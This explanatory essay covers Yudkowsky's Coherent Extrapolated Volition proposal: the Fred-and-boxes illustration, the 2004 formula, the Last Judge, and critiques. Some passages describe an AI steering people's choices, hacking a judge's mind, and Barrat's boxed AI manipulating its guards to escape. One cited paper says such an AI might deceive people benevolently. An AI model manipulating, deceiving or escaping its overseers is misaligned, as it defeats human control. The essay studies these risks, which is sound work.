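# Coherent Extrapolated Volition: an AI that acts on what people would want, and the worry that it could steer them

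## A decision, a wish, and the choice of an AI's goal

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI would act on the wishes humanity would share if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. A survey couldn't find these wishes, because nobody has formed them yet, so the AI would have to work them out from models of human minds. One worry is that an AI that models people well enough to predict their conclusions might also be able to choose those conclusions for them.

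James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, described the idea for general readers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a book about the dangers of advanced AI. The Texas Book Festival's *James Barrat* page lists films for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS, and a newer book on the same subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*. According to Macmillan Speakers, Barrat's long-standing fascination with AI culminated in interviews with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke.

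### Superintelligence and its target

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. People associate intelligence with good qualities in general, as Muehlhauser and Helm point out, so they half expect a very intelligent machine to be a decent one. But a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips would be superb at making paperclips, and its ability would give no reason to expect that it would stop once it had made enough, or that a moral argument would move it.

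Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the alignment problem into a normative part, choosing the AI's goal, and a technical part, getting the AI to hold it. The goal that builders intend an AI to have is its alignment target, a term from the title of Yudkowsky's later Arbital page on the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*.

Either choosing a goal or giving it to an AI can go wrong, even if the other succeeds. Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile may acquire a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and then cover the solar system with them. That would be a technical failure, because nobody chose that goal. In *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story that Yudkowsky cites, robots successfully pursue a bad goal. They protect human life and prevent pain and distress, but leave no room for liberty.

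In 2004 Yudkowsky called the whole enterprise "Friendly AI", and used "Friendliness" to mean the AI's objective rather than a pleasant manner. The work had three tasks: keeping a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites its own code, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing the framework for the goal so that it does not wipe out the human species by default. CEV addresses only the second task, which Yudkowsky ranked between the other two in theoretical difficulty. It is also the task people most enjoy arguing about. Yudkowsky thought this was dangerous and compared it to planning the victory party before there was any prospect of a fight.

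The two parts are probably less separate than this suggests. Gabriel questions what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, suits moral theories in which people should also maximise something. It is less obvious how to get such a system to respect a right, a claim that greater total benefit does not override. The choice of goal also depends on what builders can do technically. Arbital presents CEV as a target for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets, and recommends building a system for limited tasks first.

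### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with a puzzle. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in A, and asks for A. The person he asks knows that the diamond is in B.

Fred asks for box A, and that is his decision. His volition, in Yudkowsky's use of the word, is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two. Most listeners will understand "Fred really wants box B" even though he has just asked for box A, because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real Fred that nobody notices the step between them. That step is extrapolation, working out what an improved version of a person would want, starting from a model of the real person. Arbital gives a more everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator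 has only lemonade, so the helper brings lemonade, thinking the friend would want it if they had looked inside.

Handing Fred box A doesn't help him, even though he asked for it, and Yudkowsky states the problem in several ways. Fred will be disappointed by A and would have been happier with B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and A was only his guess at which box that was. If he had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

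These all agree in Fred's case, but they can differ. A pill that made Fred delighted with an empty box would remove his disappointment and regret. He would still have asked for A only because he thought the diamond was in it, and with better information he would still have asked for B. Volition corresponds to that informed choice. Anyone who measured success by Fred's contentment afterwards would have a reason to give him the pill.

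Fred loses a diamond if a shop assistant does exactly what he says. A gap between decision and volition does more harm when the helper is more powerful, and Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie in a bottle to lock the bottle away unless the genie attends to volition as well as decision. In Yudkowsky's view, a genie would not be helping Fred if it explained why a wish was dangerous but then granted it because an indignant Fred insisted.

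### Forecasting, extrapolating and influencing

A system that deals with Fred might forecast what he will choose, extrapolate what he would choose if he were better informed, or influence what he chooses. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

A program can predict Fred's choice without any information about what he wants. Suppose Fred has picked the left-hand box ninety of the last hundred times, and box A is on the left. A program with only that record can predict that he will pick A, and it will probably be right. It can't work out what Fred would pick with better information, because its data contain nothing about diamonds. The prediction has no effect unless someone acts on it.

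A helper can also extrapolate what Fred would want without being able to predict what he will ask for. A helper who knows that Fred wants the diamond, and that it is in box B, can conclude that Fred would take B if he knew the contents. But a helper who doesn't know which box Fred thinks holds the diamond can't predict which one he will ask for today. And a helper who says nothing and leaves the boxes alone has no effect on his choice.

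A person can influence someone's choice by accident. Suppose a cleaner moves box A to a high shelf, and Fred takes box B instead because he doesn't want to fetch a ladder. Box B contains the diamond, so Fred gets what he wanted, but the cleaner didn't predict what Fred would do or know anything about his wishes.

The influence that worries people is deliberate. A system steers people when it chooses what they see, hear or are offered so that they choose what it intends. To do this, it has to predict what Fred will pick if he hears a certain thing or if the boxes are arranged a certain way. Extrapolation requires a similar prediction, of what Fred would pick if he knew what was in the boxes. One good model of Fred could make both predictions, so it takes some care to distinguish steering from extrapolation.

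Knowing Fred's volition also settles less than it seems to. Yudkowsky lists things that a well-meaning helper might do about the boxes:

- advise Fred to ask for B, or open both boxes and let him look, which changes his decision by giving him true information;
- destroy box A with a flamethrower, which leaves him only B to choose;
- hand him B regardless, which overrides his decision without changing it;
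- quietly move the diamond into A, so that his request comes out right and he never learns that he was wrong;
- let him open the empty box, to teach him care.

Apart from the lesson in carefulness, all of these can end with Fred holding the diamond, but they differ greatly in how they treat Fred's own choice. The helper cannot choose between them knowing only that "Fred would want B". It would also need to know something else about Fred, such as whether he would mind being fooled.

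Designers of existing systems often hope to learn what people would want, but build systems that predict what people will do. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) observe that a recommender system predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences, and that people sometimes click mindlessly. They imagine a "smart" pantry meant to learn its owner's preferences from what the owner eats and stock the kitchen to match. If the owner finishes the crisps every evening and regrets it every morning, a pantry with perfect forecasts will order more crisps. By putting them within reach, it will also influence what the owner eats, whether or not anybody planned it.

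Doing better means separating what a person wants from what the person believes, and behaviour alone does not reveal either. Fred's request for A fits a man who wants the diamond and has guessed wrong, but it fits equally well a man who knows where the diamond is and prefers an empty box. Gabriel describes the general difficulty, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called "degeneracy": any observed behaviour would be the best thing to do under a large set of goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) addressed this by including the agent's mistakes in the model. Its program used an agent's movements around a simple grid to estimate the agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. This can avoid the error of a method that assumes good choices, which will conclude that the agent dislikes an option it keeps missing. The paper tested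 the program's estimates against the judgements of human subjects, on the assumption that people are good at reading each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. That assumption seems fair for juice and diamonds, but no such judges exist for wishes that nobody has yet formed.

### Naming a process instead of listing the values

Muehlhauser and Helm use a thought experiment to argue against setting an alignment target by simply writing down what is good. A "Golem Genie", unstoppably powerful and perfectly literal, will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience possible. If a machine of that kind is told to minimise human suffering,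 it finds a painless way to kill everyone. If the goal is to satisfy human desires, rewiring people until they desire only to lie on the ground may be easier than satisfying the desires they already have. This is again influence, in its most extreme form, because the machine can satisfy more desires by changing what people desire.

This argument depends largely on the genie taking the wish literally. A system whose goal followed what people mean by "minimise suffering" would not kill them all. But Bostrom (2014) urges caution in *Superintelligence* because the builders may be wrong about morality, even if the machine understands them perfectly. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be mistaken. Cat-burning was popular in sixteenth-century Paris, and 150 years before Bostrom wrote, law and custom in the American South fully supported slavery.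 An AI that permanently followed the morality of either place would have preserved its errors, and people today have little reason to think they are free of moral error themselves.

Someone sure of the right moral theory would still have to settle its details. Bostrom takes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, as an unusually simple case. Even a hedonist must decide whether pains cancel out pleasures, and whether two exact copies of the same brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. In Bostrom's view, a wrong answer to any one such question could be catastrophic, and the chance of getting a long string of them right on the first attempt is close to nil.

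Bostrom calls the alternative indirect normativity. The builders state a condition that any acceptable standard has to satisfy, or a process that would find one, rather than the values themselves, and leave the AI to work out the standard. The reason to delegate this is that a superintelligence would be better than people at intellectual work, and its beliefs on most topics would be more likely to be true. Fred's boxes are a small example. "Give Fred box B" is a direct instruction, and whoever writes it has to know where the diamond is. Someone who doesn't know can still write the indirect instruction "Give Fred the box he would ask for if he could see inside", which stays correct if somebody moves the diamond. CEV, which applies the same idea to all of humanity at once, is Bostrom's main example.

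A mild form of the idea is already in use. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic hopes Claude will be good according to the true, universal ethics, if there is one. If there isn't, the standard is the "basin of consensus" that would emerge from the "endorsed growth and extrapolation" of humanity's moral traditions. Failing that, it is the document's own ideals, as people committed to them would refine them. Nobody has computed any such extrapolation. The passage about consensus identifies a set of values by describing how people might arrive at it, but the document also states many values directly.

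Somebody still has to choose the process. Gabriel points out that when an AI system learns values from human conduct, its builders must decide whose conduct counts and whether to exclude people who are clearly unethical. Yudkowsky accepted that CEV also involves such a choice: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The instruction about Fred involves one too. "If he could see inside" corrects only his belief about what is inside. The condition could instead have been "if he had thought about it for a year" or "if he were the man he would like to be", and under either of those, Fred might not care about diamonds.

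## Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, step by step

Yudkowsky first called CEV "Collective Volition". In June 2004, in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, he announced an essay with that title on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list. He joked that if nobody objected before the Singularity, he would assume the entire species was okay with the plan.

The 2004 paper centres on a sentence of eight clauses, which Yudkowsky calls poetic, and briefly explains each clause. As a procedure, the proposal has five steps. First, the AI models the mind of every living person. Second, it works out how each person would change with certain improvements, and third, how the improved people would affect one another. Fourth, it looks for wishes that the improved people share, and fifth, it acts on those wishes.

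### Modelling a mind and improving it

To extrapolate Fred's wishes, the AI starts with what it knows about Fred, which might be a complete readout of his brain or only an approximate model of his mind. It adds other things it knows, such as where the diamond is. Then it runs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic", to estimate what Fred would want. He describes the middle of this process as "something complicated". Giving a procedure the right name doesn't make it work. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. Programmers couldn't write a good procedure in the ordinary way. They would have to teach an AI that was already generally intelligent to extrapolate.

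In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would estimate what a person would want if their mind were upgraded. Upgrading Fred might mean adding knowledge, having him sit and think for a year, or letting him grow up for another fifty years before asking his opinion. The AI would estimate his answer from its model, without changing the real Fred. This differs from extending trends in what people have wanted, which one early reader asked about. What an upgraded Fred would say is a question of fact that may be very hard, though a superintelligence should be good at answering such questions, while choosing the upgrades requires value judgements.

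### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolated wish can be a poor guide to action for several reasons. Yudkowsky names three quantities the AI should track, and expects to replace them with something more elegant once the theory is more developed.

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. The AI may predict that Fred will want a banana tomorrow, that he won't, or only that there is a 30% chance he will. The uncertainty might come from quantum randomness, from facts the AI doesn't have, or from a calculation too long to finish.

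Muddle is how much Fred's wishes contradict each other. Suppose he wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would be indignant if he didn't get one. An AI could predict both reactions with certainty and still not know whether to bring the banana, so better predictions would not remove the muddle.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred, and it also depends on how firm the steps leading to it were. His actual decision is at distance zero. He would readily agree with a short-distance wish once he heard the explanation. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument. He would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

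A person can be close to one answer and very far from another on the same subject. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and considers what code he would want a superintelligence to have. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to settle moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and versions of him whose lives went slightly differently would probably write different AIs. His answer therefore has a lot of distance and spread. But Fred already has wishes that apply to AI. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

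Yudkowsky doesn't want people to extrapolate each other's wishes beyond a short distance, because they are too unreliable at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should leave it there, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. Yudkowsky exempts the AI from this rule, arguing that it is not human and needs different precautions. The exemption lets the AI act on wishes that people today would reject if somebody described them. It seems to require an AI that extrapolates much better than people do and has no urge to meddle, and the builders would have to establish both.

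### The formula, clause by clause

The formula refers to what people would wish if they "knew more". Knowing more would correct Fred's simple mistake about the boxes. But Fred might also adamantly refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he were wrong, and still be indignant on finding box A empty. More information about the boxes does not settle what to do for him then, and Yudkowsky calls his volition in this case muddled.

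"Thought faster" covers conclusions that people would reach with more time. Suppose someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it. Yudkowsky stretches the phrase to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons. This adds distance whenever the present person would find the conclusion harder to understand.

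Both "knew more" and "thought faster" can be judged against facts outside the person. The diamond is in box B whatever anybody feels about it, and feelings don't change whether three ropes and a teddy bear can reach the banana. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) similarly argues that accuracy and competence are already part of "knew more, thought faster", and that people can check an AI for them today, though they can't check CEV's final output. According to the same paper, CEV doesn't guarantee honesty in this way, because the AI would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve of some benevolent deception.

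The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", has no outside standard of that kind. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds several other things:

- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be free of hatred would grow even after he stopped believing in such beings.
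- He hates Steve, and made up the public-spirited reason afterwards.
- If his hatred diminished, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve.

Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. This correction differs from telling Fred where the diamond is, because Fred has two conflicting wishes and the AI uses his wish to be free of hatred to discount his wish to kill. Yudkowsky justifies this on the grounds that Fred himself disapproves of hatred. The clause would presumably lead the AI to discount the scruples of a man who was ashamed of them and proud of his hatred.

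Wanting to be a better person can make Fred more or less predictable. For example, he becomes more predictable if he can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but a nicer Fred would certainly move to Australia. However, if he is unsure what kind of person he wants to be, that uncertainty could affect millions of later decisions.

Yudkowsky includes "had grown up farther together" because people also change by living with other people. He wants the AI to model conversation and other social influence, not to extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. This is partly for accuracy and partly because company can make people kinder. The AI needn't model every influence, since humanity's extrapolated volition may judge some not worth including. Yudkowsky's example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. The outcome therefore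 depends a good deal on the order of influences, because the people who judge one may already have changed under others. Arbital's short summary of CEV leaves out this clause and lists knowledge, speed and consideration of arguments, and self-knowledge with better self-control.

The formula then limits the AI to acting where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Yudkowsky has explained that "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that fit together. The word is often misread as a claim that all of them will. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone may want not to end up as paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent that outcome and leave the toppings alone. Another clause, "where our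 wishes cohere rather than interfere", covers how different people's wishes combine.

The last two clauses give people a say in the procedure itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" lets Fred exclude some of his desires. The AI first works out whether Fred wants a particular desire, such as his hatred of Steve, to count, and then works out what he would want from an AI. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

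### How 10% can outweigh 60%

In the paper, wishes cohere when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, have little muddle or spread on the point of agreement, and there is no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, but less if their opposition is muddled.

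Yudkowsky writes that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and unmuddled preference of 10%, so the proposal isn't a majority vote. The paper gives no formula for this, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose each person's wish has a weight from 0 to 1, with stronger and clearer wishes weighted higher. Out of every hundred people, sixty have a mild, confused wish for something, weighted 0.1 each, and ten have a strong, clear wish against it, weighted 0.9 each. The other thirty have no view. The weights add up to 6 in favor and 9 against, so the ten prevail.

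- For: 60 × 0.1 = 6
- Against: 10 × 0.9 = 9

The ten outweigh the sixty. If each of the sixty had a weight of 0.15, the two sides would tie, and at 0.2 the sixty would lead 12 to 9. So the outcome can depend on a small difference in how strongly the AI thinks people care, which it has to measure on one scale for everybody. Yudkowsky does not say how it would do that. Six years later, Tarleton restated the proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics* (2010) and still described parts of it as underspecified and uncertain.

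Arbital applies the idea to animals. In a world with a superintelligence, few people would gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be enough to prevent it, and vegans would not need to seize control of the AI. Arbital compares this to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a method for making decisions when unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets limited influence, and a large part of it can go to the decision that matters most under that theory. A similar limit would also keep a person who cared intensely about everything from having outsized influence on every issue, since influence used on one issue would no longer be available for the next.

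### Preventing and promoting

Yudkowsky wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". It should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about.

His reason is that some actions close off more of the future than others. If the AI rules out one of a thousand possible futures, people still have 999, but if it directs humanity into one of them, it rules out the other 999. The narrower the slice of the future the AI is trying to avoid, the less consensus it needs, and the narrower the slice it is trying to bring about, the more it needs. By this standard, even a prohibition ought to need very wide agreement if it closes off enough, as a ban on every form of transport except the bicycle would close off most of the ways people might travel.

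Suppose, again only for illustration, that the AI prevents an outcome when the weight against it exceeds the weight for it by at least 2, but brings one about only when the weight for it is greater by at least 50. With the weights from the last example, 9 against and 6 for, the AI prevents the outcome, but if the weights were reversed, it would do nothing. Under this rule, a determined minority can protect itself from a half-hearted majority but can't impose its own plans.

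Distance, muddle and spread should also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% probability that humanity's very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the prediction is wrong, people will have kept some cheesecake unnecessarily. But if they destroy something their descendants would have treasured, they might not be able to get it back.

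Yudkowsky calls the combination of spread and muddle "chaos". When there is too much of it, the AI must not guess. A young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or go through a controlled shutdown. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the required sense, and he rules out making the AI produce an answer anyway.

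Yudkowsky does allow the AI to search a little first. It might extrapolate somewhat further, or try the steps in one other order, and take the first result that is good enough. But it may search only for agreement, and it is not allowed to try every possible definition of "want" until one gives an answer.

Arbital is less ready to accept that humanity wants nothing. It argues that if an extrapolation found no sense in which many people would want to avoid becoming paperclips, the definition of volition would be at fault and the builders should rethink it. A person with contradictory wishes can still be helped. For example, someone may prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper can offer all three at once and see which the person takes, or let the person choose the toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisoned.

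The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more pessimistic. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he argued that any prediction covers a range of possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that applies across the whole range. This objection is weaker than it looks, because CEV needs agreement on some matters and can leave the rest open. It is harder to answer his other point, that an AI that finds no coherent volition and shuts itself down does nothing to stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by another method. Yudkowsky writes that a "No" before launch leaves humanity "no worse off than before", but he warns in the same paper that careless AI projects are likely to kill everyone, and a safe shutdown would leave people exposed to those projects.

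### A starting procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls the AI's first procedure the "initial dynamic". The programmers don't have to get it exactly right, because its main purpose is to find something better. They could have it work out how humanity would want an AI to extrapolate wishes, or, more generally, tell it to write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". That code might not extrapolate anything, and it might not be an AI. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should act on extrapolated wishes, the system would shut down or replace itself with something else they wanted.

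The starting procedure still has to be good enough to answer very hard questions, and it can't begin with a standard that nobody has defined. Yudkowsky's example is the nonsense word "flongy". Nobody can work out what a flongier person would mean by it without already knowing what it means. But the AI can work out what Fred would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then have that wiser Fred define wisdom again. Each round moves further from the present Fred. Different starting points may also lead to different final procedures, each of them best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this if all of them are good. But being best by its own standard is then only weak evidence in a procedure's favour, since a rival procedure might be best by its own standard too.

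In *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to the SL4 list on 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) objected to a reader's description of the collective volition as data that the AI consults about what people want. He wrote that the AI should work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, and treat its own decisions as an approximation of that. This difference bears on the worry about influence. An AI whose fixed goal was to satisfy human desires might rewire people, as the Golem Genie would. An AI that approximates humanity's own decision would, to the extent that the approximation is good, alter people in that way only if extrapolated humanity decided on it.

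The paper also describes a different role for CEV, as a lasting arrangement that people might live under, or a "Nice Place to Live". The AI would set a few background rules, comparable to laws of nature, which people could learn and understand in a reasonable time. It would not manage the details of individual lives. One present background rule is that people age, weaken and die, and Yudkowsky would like roughly the opposite.

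Partway through, Yudkowsky admitted that he "was conflating the two purposes" of a starting procedure and a system people live under permanently. He added that the paper was obsolete two days after he wrote it. People who live permanently under a system will probably want it to compromise between them and change slowly. But a starting procedure with the same rules might never move beyond its programmers' first guesses, because people would need a compromise even to agree to stop compromising. Yudkowsky therefore decided that a sufficiently strong win might have to be able to rewrite the starting procedure entirely.

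He also moved the rules about coherence and influence, including the caution about saying "yes", into the description of a place to live. They could appear in the starting procedure only if they didn't obstruct later improvements. They are therefore much weaker protection than they first seem, because the rule that lets a determined 10% block a half-hearted 60% might be missing at the start, or a strong enough majority might remove it. If most people are selfish, what such a majority might do is a separate problem.

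Yudkowsky kept CEV but revised how two of its parts fit together, and Arbital still presents it as the ideal goal for builders who could achieve it. He wrote in this passage that he might scrap the proposal entirely in 2005, which some readers have taken to mean that he disowned it almost at once.

The starting procedure still combines everyone's wishes into one result instead of serving each person separately. A collective procedure can switch to separate arrangements if extrapolated humanity prefers them, but separate procedures cannot rewrite the rules between them.

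### The Last Judge

Before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, the programmers might look at the outcome it predicts. Yudkowsky suggests they could appoint a Last Judge, somebody known for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome for them and answer only yes or no.

A good outcome may look terrible to the person judging it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is certain to horrify people today, so a judge who rejected every shocking outcome would reject all the good ones. But launching the AI without checking the outcome would break another of his rules, which is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you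 do. He leaves open whether the AI would need such a judge, whom he calls the Last Judge. He expects a more developed theory to settle this, and notes that it would be hard to set one up safely.

Until the final launch, the programmers may stop the project, either by a vote or by leaving the decision to the Last Judge. They may not adjust a running CEV to get an outcome they like better, which Yudkowsky regards as taking over the world.

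If programmers can use the off switch repeatedly and change the design each time, they are choosing among outcomes, even though they only ever say yes or no. Yudkowsky suggests allowing at least three tries, and measures the power this gives them in bits. A choice between two outcomes is one bit, among three about 1.6 bits, and among sixteen four bits. He would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. On the second or third try, the programmers might extrapolate from an idealised, generic human instead of from everybody, perhaps with an initial push toward altruism. Arbital adds a practical reason to stop early, which is that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

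Arbital illustrates the underlying trade-off with ancient Greeks who build a CEV system. Looking at the result helps them find errors but also tempts them to put their own values back in. They would see a future without glorious deaths in battle and might override it in horror. But if they refuse on principle to look and their program has a fault, it may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital's compromise is to have one person see the outcome and send out a 1 or a 0. If the answer is 0, the programmers learn nothing else. The person might sit in a room with explosives that go off on a 0.

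This protects the outcome from the programmers but leaves the judge open to manipulation. Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly "hack" the mind of anyone who looks. A system that can predict how people respond to what they see could, in principle, also predict what would make the judge say yes.

A yes-or-no answer may also be too crude. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel supposed that people with more knowledge and self-knowledge would settle into one of a few outlooks, depending partly on the surroundings in which they developed. The AI might then choose the outlook that most people reach in most surroundings, which Goertzel did not think was a good way to decide the future. A judge who wanted to divide the universe among the outlooks instead might impose something that none of their holders wanted.

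Goertzel proposed that humanity study the results of a first extrapolation. A second extrapolation would start from the people who had studied them, and so on until successive results substantially agreed. This keeps living people in the process, which Yudkowsky's version mostly doesn't. But everyone would be reading the AI's predictions of what they will want, so the results might stop changing either because the extrapolation was accurate or because people had come to want what they read. Goertzel offered the idea mainly for stimulation and amusement, not as a solution.

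*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post by Thomas Cederborg on the forum LessWrong, describes other, more ordinary ways a check can fail. An off switch may not work, and reckless people who are sure of their goal may remove it. Sensible people may also disable it if it keeps stopping the AI, they suspect a fault, and a rival team is close to launching something worse. Cederborg mainly discusses a version in which the judge is itself an extrapolated person. If the builders have misunderstood what extrapolation does to a mind, the judge may have the same defect as the plan and approve the plan. The living judge in Yudkowsky's paper avoids that problem but may be unable to understand the plan. Cederborg doesn't conclude that builders should leave the judge out, and compares it to a seatbelt, which makes a sane driver safer but is dangerous for one who thinks it gives complete protection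 in a crash.

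## James Barrat's account, and what the AI would have to predict

Barrat warns that an AI could carry out harmless-sounding requests in harmful ways. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, an AI told to keep someone safe might imprison them at home, and one asked for happiness might put them on life support and stimulate their brain's pleasure centres endlessly. To avoid this, Barrat writes, people must give the AI either a huge collection of behaviours they like or an "ironclad means for it to deduce what behavior you prefer".

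Yudkowsky expected any such collection to be too short. He pictured human psychology as a sum of hundreds of drives, U1(x) + U2(x) and so on, though he granted that minds don't work this way. If programmers copied the first ten drives fairly well, the AI would still ignore drives 11 to 245. It might then keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, as in Barrat's example of a person kept prisoner at home. CEV is a version of the other remedy, in which the AI deduces what people want.

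Barrat's phrase fits the example of Fred and the boxes well enough, since the helper deduces that Fred would prefer box B, but it leaves out most of the rest of the 2004 paper. "You prefer" most naturally refers to what you prefer now, while CEV is based on what you would want after learning and changing a good deal. The phrase also concerns one person, but CEV has to combine the wishes of billions. And it suggests that there is always a preference to deduce, whereas Yudkowsky wants the AI to do nothing where people's wishes conflict or haven't formed.

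Another of Barrat's examples is closer to the paper. An AI asked to end hunger might roast every chicken on earth or kill people after their next meal. Anybody would object to the killing on hearing the plan, but roasting every chicken might please people until they ran out. To catch that problem, an AI would have to predict what people will regret as well as check whether they object now.

Barrat doubts that anyone can build a reliably safe AI. *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (John, 2016) quotes his view that it "just seems wishful" to code safe goals, or a safe ability to generate goals, that would last while the system repeatedly rewrites itself. Yudkowsky had called keeping a goal fixed under self-modification "relatively straightforward" in theory. Their disagreement here is about the technical part of alignment, so if Barrat is right, CEV could still be the best available target,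 but choosing it would achieve little.

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* does describe manipulation, but by an AI trying to escape confinement. The book opens with the Busy Child, an AI that becomes a thousand times more intelligent than any human in two days, after its makers have disconnected it from every network. It studies them for weaknesses it can use. It might promise them money, immortality or protection from a rival nation's AI, and it could draw on the history of social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into doing things they normally wouldn't. The Busy Child predicts its guards' reactions to help it escape, because escaping would help it achieve its goals. The worry that CEV could steer people is different because it applies even to an unconfined AI that is trying to serve them.

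### How reviewers received the book

According to *Our Final Invention*, a review on Scientific American's former blog network, the argument that AI might matter more than climate change or nuclear weapons had mostly stayed within science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts before Barrat. He brought it to more people, but the reviews suggest that the warning reached them more clearly than the details of Yudkowsky's proposal.

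Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, which calls Barrat's book "terrific", reports that Yudkowsky and his colleagues hope to make sure the first human-level AI is friendly to humans. Citing Barrat, it says this will be difficult because most leading research organisations are oblivious to the problem, while the American military pays for AI weapons. It does not explain how a friendly AI would find out what people want. A review from Air University Press describes Barrat's fear that an AI told to improve human lives will ignore or misinterpret the instruction and build better copies of itself. CEV is meant to address a later problem, which arises only if the AI pursues the goal its builders chose.

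In a review titled *Our Final Invention*, Peter (2014) of the Bayesian Investor Blog thought Barrat presents Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous way than Yudkowsky does. He also thought Barrat wasn't curious enough about why many people who claim to be AI experts disagree. John, who shares many of Barrat's concerns, called the book a "rhetorical tract". He pointed out that Barrat attributes human feelings to machines despite warning readers not to, and that in the book Yudkowsky tells him off for assuming a superintelligence would have a "so over that" emotion.

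John's complaint is mostly about tone, and the book's warning could be sound even if he is right. The loss of rigour matters more for understanding CEV, because "deduce" covers several predictions about different things, only some of which anyone could check.

### What improved people would want, and what real people will regret

The central prediction in CEV is about people who will never exist, and who in Arbital's version would know everything the AI knows. Unlike a rain forecast, a prediction of what Fred would say with an AI's knowledge can't be checked by waiting, unless somebody actually gives him that knowledge.

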